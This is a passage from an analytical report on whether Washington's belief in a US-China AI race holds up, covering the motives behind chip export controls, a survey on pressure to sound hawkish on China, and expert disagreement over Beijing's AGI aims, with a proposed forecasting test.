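| China's commerce ministry | None | Objects to American efforts to hold China back (4) |
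| Lifland | A Chinese victory would matter; slow China down if talks fail (part of 4) | Speeding up (4), slowing means losing (5) |

None of these positions depends on claim 2. The limit Amodei sees on how far America can slow down applies if Chinese companies keep going, whatever Beijing plans.

### Asking what would end each party's support

People in a coalition want the same policy for different reasons. If the camps have converged, they have also come to share the reasons. Their public statements may sound the same in either case, so an investigator should ask each party what would make it stop supporting export controls. Four imagined changes would separate the motives:

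1. Researchers find a reliable way to keep any AI system under control. Someone who supports the controls only to buy time for safety no longer needs them, while a hawk wants them as much as before.
2. China accepts a slowdown that inspectors can verify. A safety advocate might offer chips in return. A hawk would worry about what China did with the chips once the agreement ended.
3. China becomes a democracy. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic's concern was with authoritarian government and not with China as a nation, so the company should relax. Someone who wants America to remain the strongest power should not.
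4. New evidence shows that the controls are helping China build its own chip industry so quickly that the American lead is shrinking. Both camps should then withdraw their support. If someone would keep the controls even so, neither reason can be the whole explanation.

Some of the answers are already public. Lifland would pause and seek a deal first, and would try to slow China down only if negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely, but that condition applies to development, not to lifting the chip controls. He wants to keep the controls while coordinating with China, so talks alone would not change his mind. A reporter could ask him whether a verified slowdown would. Anthropic's position on chips is therefore now close to the hawks', whatever its original reason.

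The camps are further apart on speed. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, and *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, attacked Amodei personally. But these commentators never depended on the alliance, so it would be more useful to ask Feith, Alperovitch and Pottinger whether they would let American labs give up any of the lead that the controls create in order to slow down for safety. If they refused, the safety advocates would be helping to build a lead that their allies do not intend to use for safety.

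People can answer hypothetical questions without facing any consequences, and they often misjudge what they would do. An investigator should get their answers in writing and compare them with later conduct. The talks between Washington and Beijing could supply a real case. If China offered to limit its most advanced AI in exchange for chips, each camp would have to decide whether it wanted those limits more than it wanted to keep the chips from China.

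## Measuring what dissent on China costs in Washington

Some people who say America must win the AI race may have doubts that they keep quiet to protect their careers. The political scientists Cerny and Truex (2024) asked about this in confidential surveys and interviews with Americans who work on foreign policy, though their study, *Under Pressure*, covered China policy in general and not AI. Many respondents described pressure to sound tough on China, but they also disagreed with one another far more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests.

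### From engagement to competition

For decades American governments tried to draw China into the international system through trade and diplomacy, a policy called engagement. According to The Wire China, Washington began to turn away from engagement in Trump's first term, when his White House became hawkish faster than the foreign policy establishment. Lawmakers in both parties and foreign policy professionals followed. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Biden's Indo-Pacific policy, said the period of engagement "has come to an end".

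In *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making*, the sociologist David McCourt (2022) attributes much of this turn to a struggle for status among America's China experts. As Cerny and Truex summarise his account, the established supporters of engagement lost their influence after the 2016 election to advisers they had sidelined, many of whom distrusted anyone with close ties to China. Biden later appointed people with more conventional backgrounds but kept the policy of competition. If the change had depended only on who held the jobs, some of it should have reversed. Either China's conduct had persuaded the new officials too, or the new way of talking about China had become hard to abandon.

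In early 2023 the House of Representatives set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. After its first hearing, the CNN host Fareed Zakaria wrote that it had reminded him of the 1950s and called the agreement on China "a classic example of groupthink". One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees, who knew the committee's internal workings, thought the charge was premature because its members had argued a good deal over what to recommend. A televised hearing is poor evidence either way, since politicians are speaking to voters as well as to one another.

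### What 495 professionals said

Cerny and Truex registered their hypotheses in August 2023, before they had any results. They expected people to overstate their support for containing China, and junior staff to feel the most pressure to do so. They then emailed 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organisations, and 495 took the survey. A random half had to enter their names first and learned that the researchers could see their answers. The other half answered anonymously. If worries about reputation make people sound more hawkish, the named half should have given more hawkish answers.

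About 86 per cent of respondents viewed the Chinese government unfavourably, and they gave China an average rating of 33 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They agreed much less about policy. The table shows the answers of the anonymous half, weighted to match the party balance of the Washington area.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new Cold War with China | 3% | 4% | 93% |
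| Engagement was a failure in the long run | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Without rapid action to contain China, America and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Universities should restrict Chinese students' access | 17% | 20% | 63% |
| The US military should defend Taiwan against an invasion | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Washington should cooperate with Beijing on shared concerns | 78% | 9% | 13% |

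At the end of the survey, 108 people (21.8 per cent) said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy. The rate was about 34 per cent among the least confrontational quarter of respondents and 16 per cent among the most confrontational. About 75 people described what had happened, and 60 of them reported pressure to be more hawkish or critical. One recalled that superiors at a think tank had suggested wording that made China sound more threatening than the author believed it was, but the author refused.

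Having to give a name made little difference on average. Named respondents were somewhat more likely to call China an enemy, but the margin of error included zero. But among people who reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy, favour containing it quickly and support defending Taiwan, typically by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

The 55 interviews, held between August 2023 and July 2024, help explain what people meant by pressure. Bosses rarely censored people directly, and most interviewees felt able to say what they thought, especially to close colleagues. They worried more about whose careers were advancing. People who hoped to serve in government chose their words more carefully than those who had given up on it, and younger staff said their mentors had warned them to watch their reputations. Several Chinese Americans said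 others questioned their loyalty. One interviewee had received death threats from members of the public over views on China policy.

### Sounding tougher than one is

One interviewee guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points out of ten, so someone who was really a five talked about China like a seven. The same interviewee thought they did this mainly when talking about China in general, and seldom misstated their views on particular policies. Interviewees also called this exaggeration "hawkflation".

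Cerny and Truex think that people rarely lie outright about their views and more often practise "discourse mirroring", putting their advice in the prevailing language of threat to make it persuasive. For example, a think-tank researcher briefing a congressional office might agree that China is a serious challenge before arguing for talks with Beijing. The researcher may well believe both points. One interviewee compared the method to marriage, where it helps to acknowledge a spouse's complaint before disagreeing with it. Others avoided the word "engagement" in front of members of Congress. The more hawkish interviewees did not report having to soften their language.

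Listeners may then mistake the preamble for the speaker's main view. Cerny, quoted in The Wire China, said that because everyone uses this more confrontational language, people may seem more hawkish than they are. He and Truex suspect this causes some pluralistic ignorance, in which professionals overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are. They did not ask respondents to estimate their colleagues' views, so this remains a guess.

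Mirroring also makes public documents about AI harder to interpret. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservative audiences in AI safety. In Axios's *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), he said that America must talk to China about AI from a position of strength and that the Chinese Communist Party is "obviously" an adversary. He may believe this, but anyone who wanted those audiences to accept talks would have good reason to start by saying the same thing. Counting mentions of the Chinese threat will therefore tend to overstate how many people are persuaded by it.

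Threats are also easier to raise than to dismiss. One interviewee described a campaign against American cities that bought metro cars from a Chinese state company, on the grounds that the cars could carry spying equipment. The interviewee thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Someone who doubts that Beijing has a secret AGI programme has the same difficulty, and may decide that the argument is not worth having.

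### How much weight the study can bear

Only 6.3 per cent of the people invited took part. Those who cared most about the climate of opinion on China, or disliked it most, may have been the most likely to respond, which would make pressure look more common than it is. People who had already left the field could not respond, which would have the opposite effect. Only 31 respondents called themselves Republicans, or 56 counting those who leaned Republican. Weighting gives those 56 more influence but does not correct for any differences between them and the Republicans who ignored the email. Cerny and Truex disclose that they are both Democrats with publicly known, less confrontational views on China.

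A larger problem is that some people left the survey after it asked for their names. The anonymous group had 273 members and the named group had 222. Those who quit tended to have warmer views of China. Cerny and Truex argue that these departures make the measured effects too small, which would be true if the people who quit were the most likely to change their answers. But the departures could also create the appearance of an effect where there was none. If both groups started with 273 people who averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale of hawkishness, and the 51 who left the named group averaged 2.0, the remaining 222 would average 2.61 even though nobody had changed an answer.

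The result for the pressured subgroup is even less secure. Respondents answered the question about pressure last, after half of them had given their names. Some of that half may have been reluctant to admit to pressure, so those who did could differ from the people who admitted it anonymously. The comparison would then mix this difference with the effect of giving a name. The subgroup had only 108 members across both conditions, and Cerny and Truex label its results exploratory.

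They also looked at 14 subgroups on three main measures, which makes 42 comparisons. If naming had no effect on anyone, about two of those would still be statistically significant by chance. Chance could therefore explain another of their results, that senior people gave colder answers about China when named while junior people did not. They had predicted the reverse, and senior interviewees near retirement said they felt hardly any pressure.

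Even if the subgroup result is right, a shift of a quarter to half a point among 21.8 per cent of people would move the whole community's average by only 0.05 to 0.11 points, provided that nobody else moved. A survey this small would probably not detect that. If answers have a standard deviation of about one point, the margin of error on the difference between groups of 273 and 222 people is about 0.18 points either way. The lack of an average effect therefore rules out a large distortion but not a small one.

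The experiment may also understate the pressure in ordinary working life, because only two researchers and their institutions could see the names. A person who answers Princeton candidly might be more guarded with a future employer. On the other hand, the 21.8 per cent figure includes colleagues' experiences as well as respondents' own, from any point in their careers, so two people in the same office could both be reporting one incident.

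The study's main limitation as evidence about the race consensus is that none of the survey's policy questions concerned AI. The survey took place in 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essay and DeepSeek's R1, and the interviews ended in July 2024, a month after the essay appeared. Only 15 respondents worked in government at the time. The study is good evidence that some people in Washington are careful about what they say on China, and fairly good evidence that they disagree about policy. It does not measure how many privately doubt that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first (claim 2).

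The December 2024 text is a draft with small inconsistencies. It gives the share reporting pressure as 21.8 per cent in one place and 21.4 in another, apparently because the second figure is based on 505 respondents instead of 495. Truex was still presenting the work in March 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Under Pressure* (2026), and no journal version seems to have appeared.

*Divisions on US-China Policy* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2021) compared how foreign policy professionals and the American public saw the threat from China. Kafura also compared a William & Mary poll of international relations scholars with a poll of the public, and found significant differences as well as similarities in how the two groups wanted to approach China. Scholars with tenure have less to fear from Washington employers, so a large gap between them and think-tank staff would be worth investigating.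 It would not prove that the staff were hiding their views, because people choose workplaces that suit their opinions, as many of Cerny and Truex's interviewees had.

Older confidential surveys could help show whether specialists used to speak more freely. In *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China*, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes five survey-based reports it wrote for American foundations over 25 years. All five were internal, but the Carnegie Corporation later published a shortened, anonymous version of the latest. An investigator could ask to see the other four.

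### The reaction to Senator Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol about the danger of losing control of AI. His guests were Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and two Chinese experts, Tsinghua professor Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called the story of a US-China AI race inaccurate. He accepted that the two countries were rivals but proposed "safe zones" where their scientists could work together on safety standards.

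The criticism began before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported in *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The investor Marc Andreessen also objected. Fox News pointed out that Xue chairs an AI governance committee backed by China's science ministry and that Zeng has ties to it. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to the aggregator Particle News.

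Not all of these criticisms should count as pressure to conform. The Post's editorial argued against a proposal, and a listener would want to know Xue's official position. Crawford's remark, however, was about Sanders's loyalty. One of Cerny and Truex's respondents cited accusations of that kind as a reason for speaking less, after people had repeatedly suggested that China must be paying for any balanced opinion. An investigator could measure pressure in a case like this by sorting the published criticism into objections to the argument and objections to the speaker's patriotism, then doing the same for a hawkish event of similar prominence.

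Sanders was not deterred. He told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). But many in the audience were congressional staff, and a young aide who wants a job in the next administration can't survive being called a security threat as easily as a senator with loyal voters can. It would be more informative to find out whether the aides who organised the panel later received fewer invitations or job offers than similar colleagues.

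Some of what the panel asked for became government policy within months. In September, while the administration was still citing the race as a reason not to slow down, Bessent said he was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks", according to *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). By November he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Zeng had warned the panel against letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the two leaders later agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

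Bessent could fairly say that he had not changed his mind, because negotiating for one's country is different from advising its legislators as a foreign expert. He also kept insisting on American leadership. Still, cooperation on AI safety was evidently conceivable in Washington in 2026. How much trouble the idea caused depended partly on who proposed it and whether they first said that America must stay ahead.

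### Why pressure does not prove the consensus wrong

People who hold an unpopular view of China may be facing justified disagreement, as a doctor who doubted that smoking causes cancer would. Many of Cerny and Truex's interviewees rejected the word "groupthink" because they saw Congress, the White House and the journals arguing constantly. Another interviewee thought both sides had a point, because the debate covers a narrow range overall and everyone agrees that China is bad, but people fight over what to do about it. Cerny and Truex largely agreed, and noticed that people at the edge of the accepted range were the most likely to speak of groupthink.

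Hawkish views can also be a response to what China has done. Cerny and Truex call Chinese foreign policy under Xi Jinping a key reason relations have worsened. Their respondents' reasons for disliking the Chinese government included repression at home and military coercion of American allies. Some interviewees thought Washington still underestimated the threat. Another, whose views were near the middle of the range, thought Washington had underestimated it for a very long time and now exaggerated it in many ways.

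Pressure can also work against the hawks. Two interviewees recalled that China hawks were marginal when free trade was in fashion. A survey respondent in global development described an unwritten expectation to support cooperation with Beijing on health and climate. The figure of 21.8 per cent therefore needs to be compared with figures from other policy fields, which nobody has yet done. If a fifth of the people who work on Russia or farm subsidies would report the same thing, the China field is not unusual.

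Pressure to agree makes agreement weaker evidence. If ten officials say that Beijing is racing to AGI and three of them would have said so whatever they believed, at most seven of the statements are evidence of what the speaker believes, and a listener cannot tell which seven.

### A survey of AI policy staff

A study of the race consensus would need a list of the people who work on AI and China policy, including congressional committee staff, officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, think-tank researchers and AI labs' policy teams. It should also include people who left those jobs in the past five years, since some may have left because of pressure to conform. A university with no stake in AI policy would be a better host than an AI lab or an advocacy group. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy Survey Lab at William & Mary, which helped Lin and Ralston (2026)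 with expert surveys, has relevant experience.

Respondents should answer separate questions on each of the five claims, giving probabilities where possible, such as the chance that the Chinese government is now trying to reach AGI before America does. They should also estimate their colleagues' average answer. The question about pressure should come before any request for a name. It should cover pressure the respondent has personally experienced in the past year, in either direction, and what form it took, which could range from an eye-roll at a meeting to a withdrawn job offer.

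Asking for names would probably drive people away again. Researchers would also need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.1 points, if answers have a standard deviation of about one point. Washington may not have that many AI policy staff willing to take part.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without asking any individual to reveal theirs. Everyone sees the same four statements about AI policy and reports only how many they agree with, not which ones. A random half also see a fifth: "The Chinese government is probably not trying to reach AGI first." If those shown four statements agree with 1.9 on average and those shown five agree with 2.3, then about 40 per cent agree with the fifth. The estimate is again imprecise, because with 250 people in each half the margin of error would be about 18 percentage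 points.

With a small population, it may be more practical to survey people anonymously and then ask, for each claim, whether they would let a newspaper print their answer under their name. If doubters refused much more often than believers, that would be direct evidence of a penalty for dissent, though the question is hypothetical. Researchers would have to separately count staff whose employers forbid all press contact.

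None of this measures the professional penalty for dissent. Researchers could ask people who hire AI policy staff to rate invented candidates whose records are identical except for one published article. Some raters would see an article arguing that China is racing to AGI, others one arguing that it is not, and the rest one on an unrelated subject such as broadband. Comparing the first two groups' ratings with the third's would show whether employers punish doubt, reward belief or do both. If they did neither, junior staff would be holding back to avoid a penalty that their mentors warn about but employers mostly don't impose.

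Protecting respondents' anonymity takes more care here than in a survey of 7,841 people. There may be only one woman in her thirties who handles chip exports for a particular committee, so her age, sex and employer would identify her. Researchers should ask for as few such details as they can and promise in advance not to publish results for very small groups.

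## Comparing what China specialists and technologists say about China's aims

A survey of AI policy staff could show how many people in Washington privately doubt that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first (claim 2), but not whether the doubters are right. An outsider has to ask experts about that, and two kinds of experts tend to disagree. Most China specialists, who know the country's language, politics and institutions, think the government has other goals. Technologists, who build or study AI systems, more often think it is racing or soon will be.

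The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that many people around the AI industry told him they were not China experts and then defended an American strategy that depended on understanding China. Conversely, someone can know how the Party drafts its plans without knowing how near AGI is.

### The case that Beijing wants something else

The main document the specialists rely on is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, which does not mention AGI. Matt Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the omission matters because officials, companies and investors across the country learn from such plans what the leadership will reward. After the national AI plan of 2017, the party chief of one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund, and a district police bureau in Beijing bought software for tracking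 people. The new plan calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation, and sets a target of 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027. Money, chips and skilled people are scarce in China, so Sheehan takes the direction of the Party's biggest AI campaign as a sign of its priorities.

Sheehan concedes that a small secret programme would not need a public campaign. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, has suggested that the talk of applications is a smoke screen, and Sheehan says nobody can rule this out.

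The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan's call to "explore" paths to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan points out that the government's work report for 2026 does not mention AGI. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching over several years but not urgent. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, so the brief treatment of AGI does not reflect a lack of interest in AI.

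Even that half-sentence is open to dispute. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a machine that equals people. Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is. The 2026 plan later lists general-purpose large models separately, so the drafters would have named the same thing twice if they had meant only versatile models. Her argument is persuasive and removes one piece of evidence for the specialists' view, though "explore" still does not mean "race".

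The specialists also look at what the government does with computing power. Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would have to centralise computing power, and finds no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan does continue a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer, who analyses Chinese policy at the consultancy Trivium, told DigiChina that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. That would reduce waste, but it would not gather chips in one place to train one enormous model. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan also explores building "ultra-large" computing clusters, which could serve either purpose, so it would be useful to find out who gets to use them.

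I think Transformer's test is also too narrow. American companies are trying to reach AGI without the government pooling their chips, and Chinese companies could do the same. The lack of pooling is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but much weaker evidence against a race that companies run with state support.

Spending figures support the same conclusion. The radio station WMAL (2025), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, puts the state AI fund that China launched in January 2025 at $8.4 billion. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, cites $650 billion in AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 alone, about 77 times as much. The comparison is rough because Chinese companies also spend their own money on AI. Chan thinks these companies are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

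Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he does not see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so it would make little sense for them to stake everything on scale, while China's industry and data suit a strategy of using AI widely. If she is right, that strategy partly reflects a shortage of chips and capital, and might change if the shortage ended.

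Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest claim, calling the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He mainly studies the risks of AI, so his agreement should not count as another independent assessment of Chinese policy.

### The case for expecting a race

Technologists start with China's AI companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2025 that his lab was betting on three routes to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also called Z.ai), describes giving an artificial brain hands and feet so that it can learn from what happens when it acts. Zhang said this shortly before his company went public, a time when chief executives in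 any country tend to promote their companies.

The work of Chinese labs is better evidence of China's aims than plans and speeches are. Qian reports that in February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Neither described this as AI improving itself, which many American researchers expect to lead to AGI. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was reporting that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Qian's conclusion is a problem for the specialists, because it means that counting references to AGI in plans and speeches is a poor way to judge how hard China is pushing.

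Chinese companies' aims may differ from the government's. Graylin, a technologist who sides with the specialists, says that Chinese labs mostly compete with one another for customers, and that Beijing knew little about DeepSeek's methods before January 2025. But he accepts that the state can redirect companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, as it did when it pressed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

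State funding and travel limits show that Beijing values its AI industry. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. A government might well treat jet engine experts the same way, so these measures support claim 1, that China is a serious competitor, more than claim 2.

A stronger argument is that Beijing may change its mind, so even if Sheehan and Chan are right about today's policy, their account may not predict next year's. Qian quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, as relieved that China did not yet seem to believe in AGI but afraid of what it might do if it came to believe late, when catching up would cost more. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that China privately feared this American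 model, which it cannot access and which is good at finding flaws in software. Scientists can also reach the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who regards AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the world, briefed Xi and the rest of the Politburo in April 2025.

Finally, China might be dangerous without leading in AI or trying to. Bill Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls it an "aggressive fast follower" whose labs trail by months at a fraction of the cost. He doubts that either country will gain lasting dominance, and worries more about cheap Chinese models that spread the Party's values abroad. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes a hypothetical Chinese model, GLM 6, that turns out to find unknown software flaws as well as Mythos does, which could happen even if nobody in Beijing wanted AGI.

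This is a good reason to prepare for capable Chinese models whatever Beijing intends. But it does not support claim 2, and it is an odd reason for the United States to race, because a follower that learns from the leader has more to copy when the leader speeds up.

### Specialists on the other side, and Beijing's recent statements

Some China specialists agree with the technologists. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson argues that the Party treats advanced research and wide use as two parts of one strategy, so evidence that it is pursuing wide use does not show that it is neglecting advanced research. He cites a good deal of evidence. Beijing's city government and two ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020. In 2023 the city published measures calling for new paths to AGI and for pooled computing across several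 clouds. Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month as Xi's Politburo session on AI.

Johnson's case is weaker where he applies the term "AGI" too broadly. He says the AI+ plan sets targets linked to AGI, but the targets concern the use of AI agents and models, which a government might want in its factories whether or not it believed in AGI. He also cites two competitions for "general artificial intelligence innovation application", one of which offered subsidies to projects that settled in Anhui province. The titles suggest that local officials were using the phrase to mean useful products, and Costigan reads it the same way.

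Researchers at CSET say that China is ahead in applying AI but has "by no means de-emphasized" general AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the city's practice of exposing AI to real-world problems as part of an effort to reach general AI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but also finds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn in the physical world. If these scientists are right, the robots and factories that Chan sees as a different goal could also be a slower route to AGI.

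CNAS, a Washington think tank that works on defence, reaches a similar position in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). It considers four possible interpretations of China and finds a mixture of all four. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

Chinese statements since September 2026 mostly fit that middle view. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including a threat to the regime's security. A column in Singapore's Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart.

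The State Council discussed the AI+ Initiative on 16 October. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that ministers wanted practical applications to drive innovation, along with better algorithms, more computing power and stronger risk assessment. It does not mention AGI. On 1 December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported the planning agency's figure of more than 80 per cent AI penetration in key industries. An official named mining, work at heights and disaster response as priorities.

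An article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, is harder to fit into this picture. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned in mid-November that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. Still, people who warn of an intelligence explosion presumably think one is possible, which weakens the argument that such ideas are foreign to Chinese officials. Leaders who came to share the fear would have reasons both to hurry and to be careful, so the article makes a change of policy more likely but doesn't show in which direction.

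### Why the two groups disagree

China specialists and technologists read different things. An essay from the Lowy Institute describes people in San Francisco who insist that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips, although Beijing has claimed the island for about seven decades. People who know China mainly through AI tend to see AI behind whatever it does. Specialists, by contrast, tend to trust official documents, which may omit what outsiders most want to know.

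Specialists and technologists also weigh intentions and capabilities differently. Specialists infer China's aims from plans, budgets and what gets an official promoted. Many technologists, like military planners, ask what China could do, because a government can change its intentions in a week while a chip factory takes years to build. Capabilities matter more for deciding how well to guard American labs, while intentions matter more for judging whether China would keep racing if the United States paused.

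China specialists and technologists may disagree most about AI itself. Someone who expects AGI within two years will think that any well-informed government must soon pursue it, and will take Beijing's silence as ignorance or concealment. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away will find a plan for better factories sensible. The Wire China reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent. China specialists can establish that the advisers held this view, but have no special authority on whether it was right. An interviewer could ask both groups to suppose that AGI will arrive in 2029 and then estimate the chance that Beijing will be racing by 2028. If their answers were close, much of the dispute would be about AI rather than China.

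Specialists can also make the same mistake. In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had rested on a mistaken expectation that engagement would open up China's economy and politics. Critics of engagement say that China experts shared and encouraged this error. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied that engagement's supporters had mostly had more modest aims, so it is unclear how many experts made the prediction. But the criticism is still a good reason not to settle the AGI question by counting how many specialists agree, particularly when they all cite the same few plans.

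Technologists also have a track record on China's aims. Sam Altman reportedly claimed in 2017 that China had an AGI project, but no public evidence has supported this. In October 2026, the State Council was still promoting AI applications, months after the date when *AI 2027* depicted the Party recognizing the importance of AGI. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as only one plausible path, so this mismatch counts against it less than it would against a confident forecast.

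### How to make the comparison fair

Journalists usually find experts by asking other experts, which favours people who already agree. Transformer quotes Sheehan, Chan, Webster and Ng but not Johnson. An investigator should first set a rule for whom to include, such as everyone who has published on Chinese AI policy using Chinese-language sources since 2023, and a matching rule for technologists. People who meet both rules should form a separate group.

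Everyone should then receive the same documents, with the disputed Chinese term left untranslated and explained in a note. The questions should describe AGI instead of naming it, for example as AI that can do nearly all the work of a software company's staff. Otherwise, a Chinese scientist who thinks AGI needs a body and an American who thinks it needs only code would be answering different questions. It also helps to split claim 2 into three questions: whether China's leaders have made reaching such AI before America a goal, whether they would adopt that goal within a year of seeing an American lab succeed, and what the companies' aims are. Respondents should answer privately before they see anyone else's answers.

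### Turning the dispute into predictions

The two sides can argue about the word "explore" indefinitely, but they should expect different things to happen. These four predictions would make them say so:

1. The government work report of March 2027 will list progress towards AGI among the year's tasks.
2. By 31 December 2027, two news organisations with separate sources will report that Beijing has ordered at least two leading AI companies to pool their chips to train one model.
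3. By 31 December 2027, the central government will announce at least 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for training general-purpose models.
4. By 31 December 2027, a Chinese lab will release a downloadable model that matches Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to a tester both sides have accepted beforehand.

The second and third are the most directly relevant to claim 2. The first is easy to check but is weaker evidence, because a government can add a phrase to a report without spending anything. The fourth tests the worry about a fast follower and is compatible with either view of Beijing's aims.

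Each side gives a probability for every prediction. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the score they should expect is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating worsens the score they should expect.

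Suppose a specialist and a technologist gave the invented probabilities below, and the first and fourth events happened.

| Prediction | Specialist | Technologist | Happened? | Specialist's penalty | Technologist's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI in the work report | 15% | 40% | Yes | 0.7225 | 0.3600 |
| 2. Pooled chips | 5% | 25% | No | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| 3. 100 billion yuan | 10% | 35% | No | 0.0100 | 0.1225 |
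| 4. Model that matches Mythos | 60% | 85% | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.0225 |
| Average | | | | 0.224 | 0.142 |

The technologist wins, but the specialist would have won by 0.049 to 0.092 if the work report had left out that one phrase. Four predictions are too few to decide who understands China better, and the investigator should publish the score for each one as well as the average. In this example, the specialist did far better on the second and third predictions, which matter most for judging whether Beijing is racing. The result would depend less on a single event if a dozen people on each side made new predictions every six months.

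Both sides also have to agree in advance who will judge the outcomes and how to treat ambiguous reports. They are forecasting public evidence, so a lack of reports would not rule out a programme. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing has begun a large AGI programme. They also think a real programme would have a 50 per cent chance of coming to light by the end of 2027, and that if there is none, there is a 2 per cent chance of a false report. If nothing appears by then, their estimate should fall to about 18 per cent.

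Predicting the side effects of a secret programme would help with this. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Chinese labs publish a lot, so the two sides could also forecast how many of the senior researchers who signed DeepSeek's and Alibaba's main papers in 2026 will still be publishing at the end of 2027.

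## Choosing a method to test a consensus

Forecasts about Beijing's aims can take a year or more to check, and officials often have to decide sooner. Psychologists and intelligence agencies have devised several ways to test the reasoning behind a belief in the meantime. Many organisations adopt these methods because they sound sensible, but some of the best known have done poorly in experiments.

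### Janis's advice to leaders

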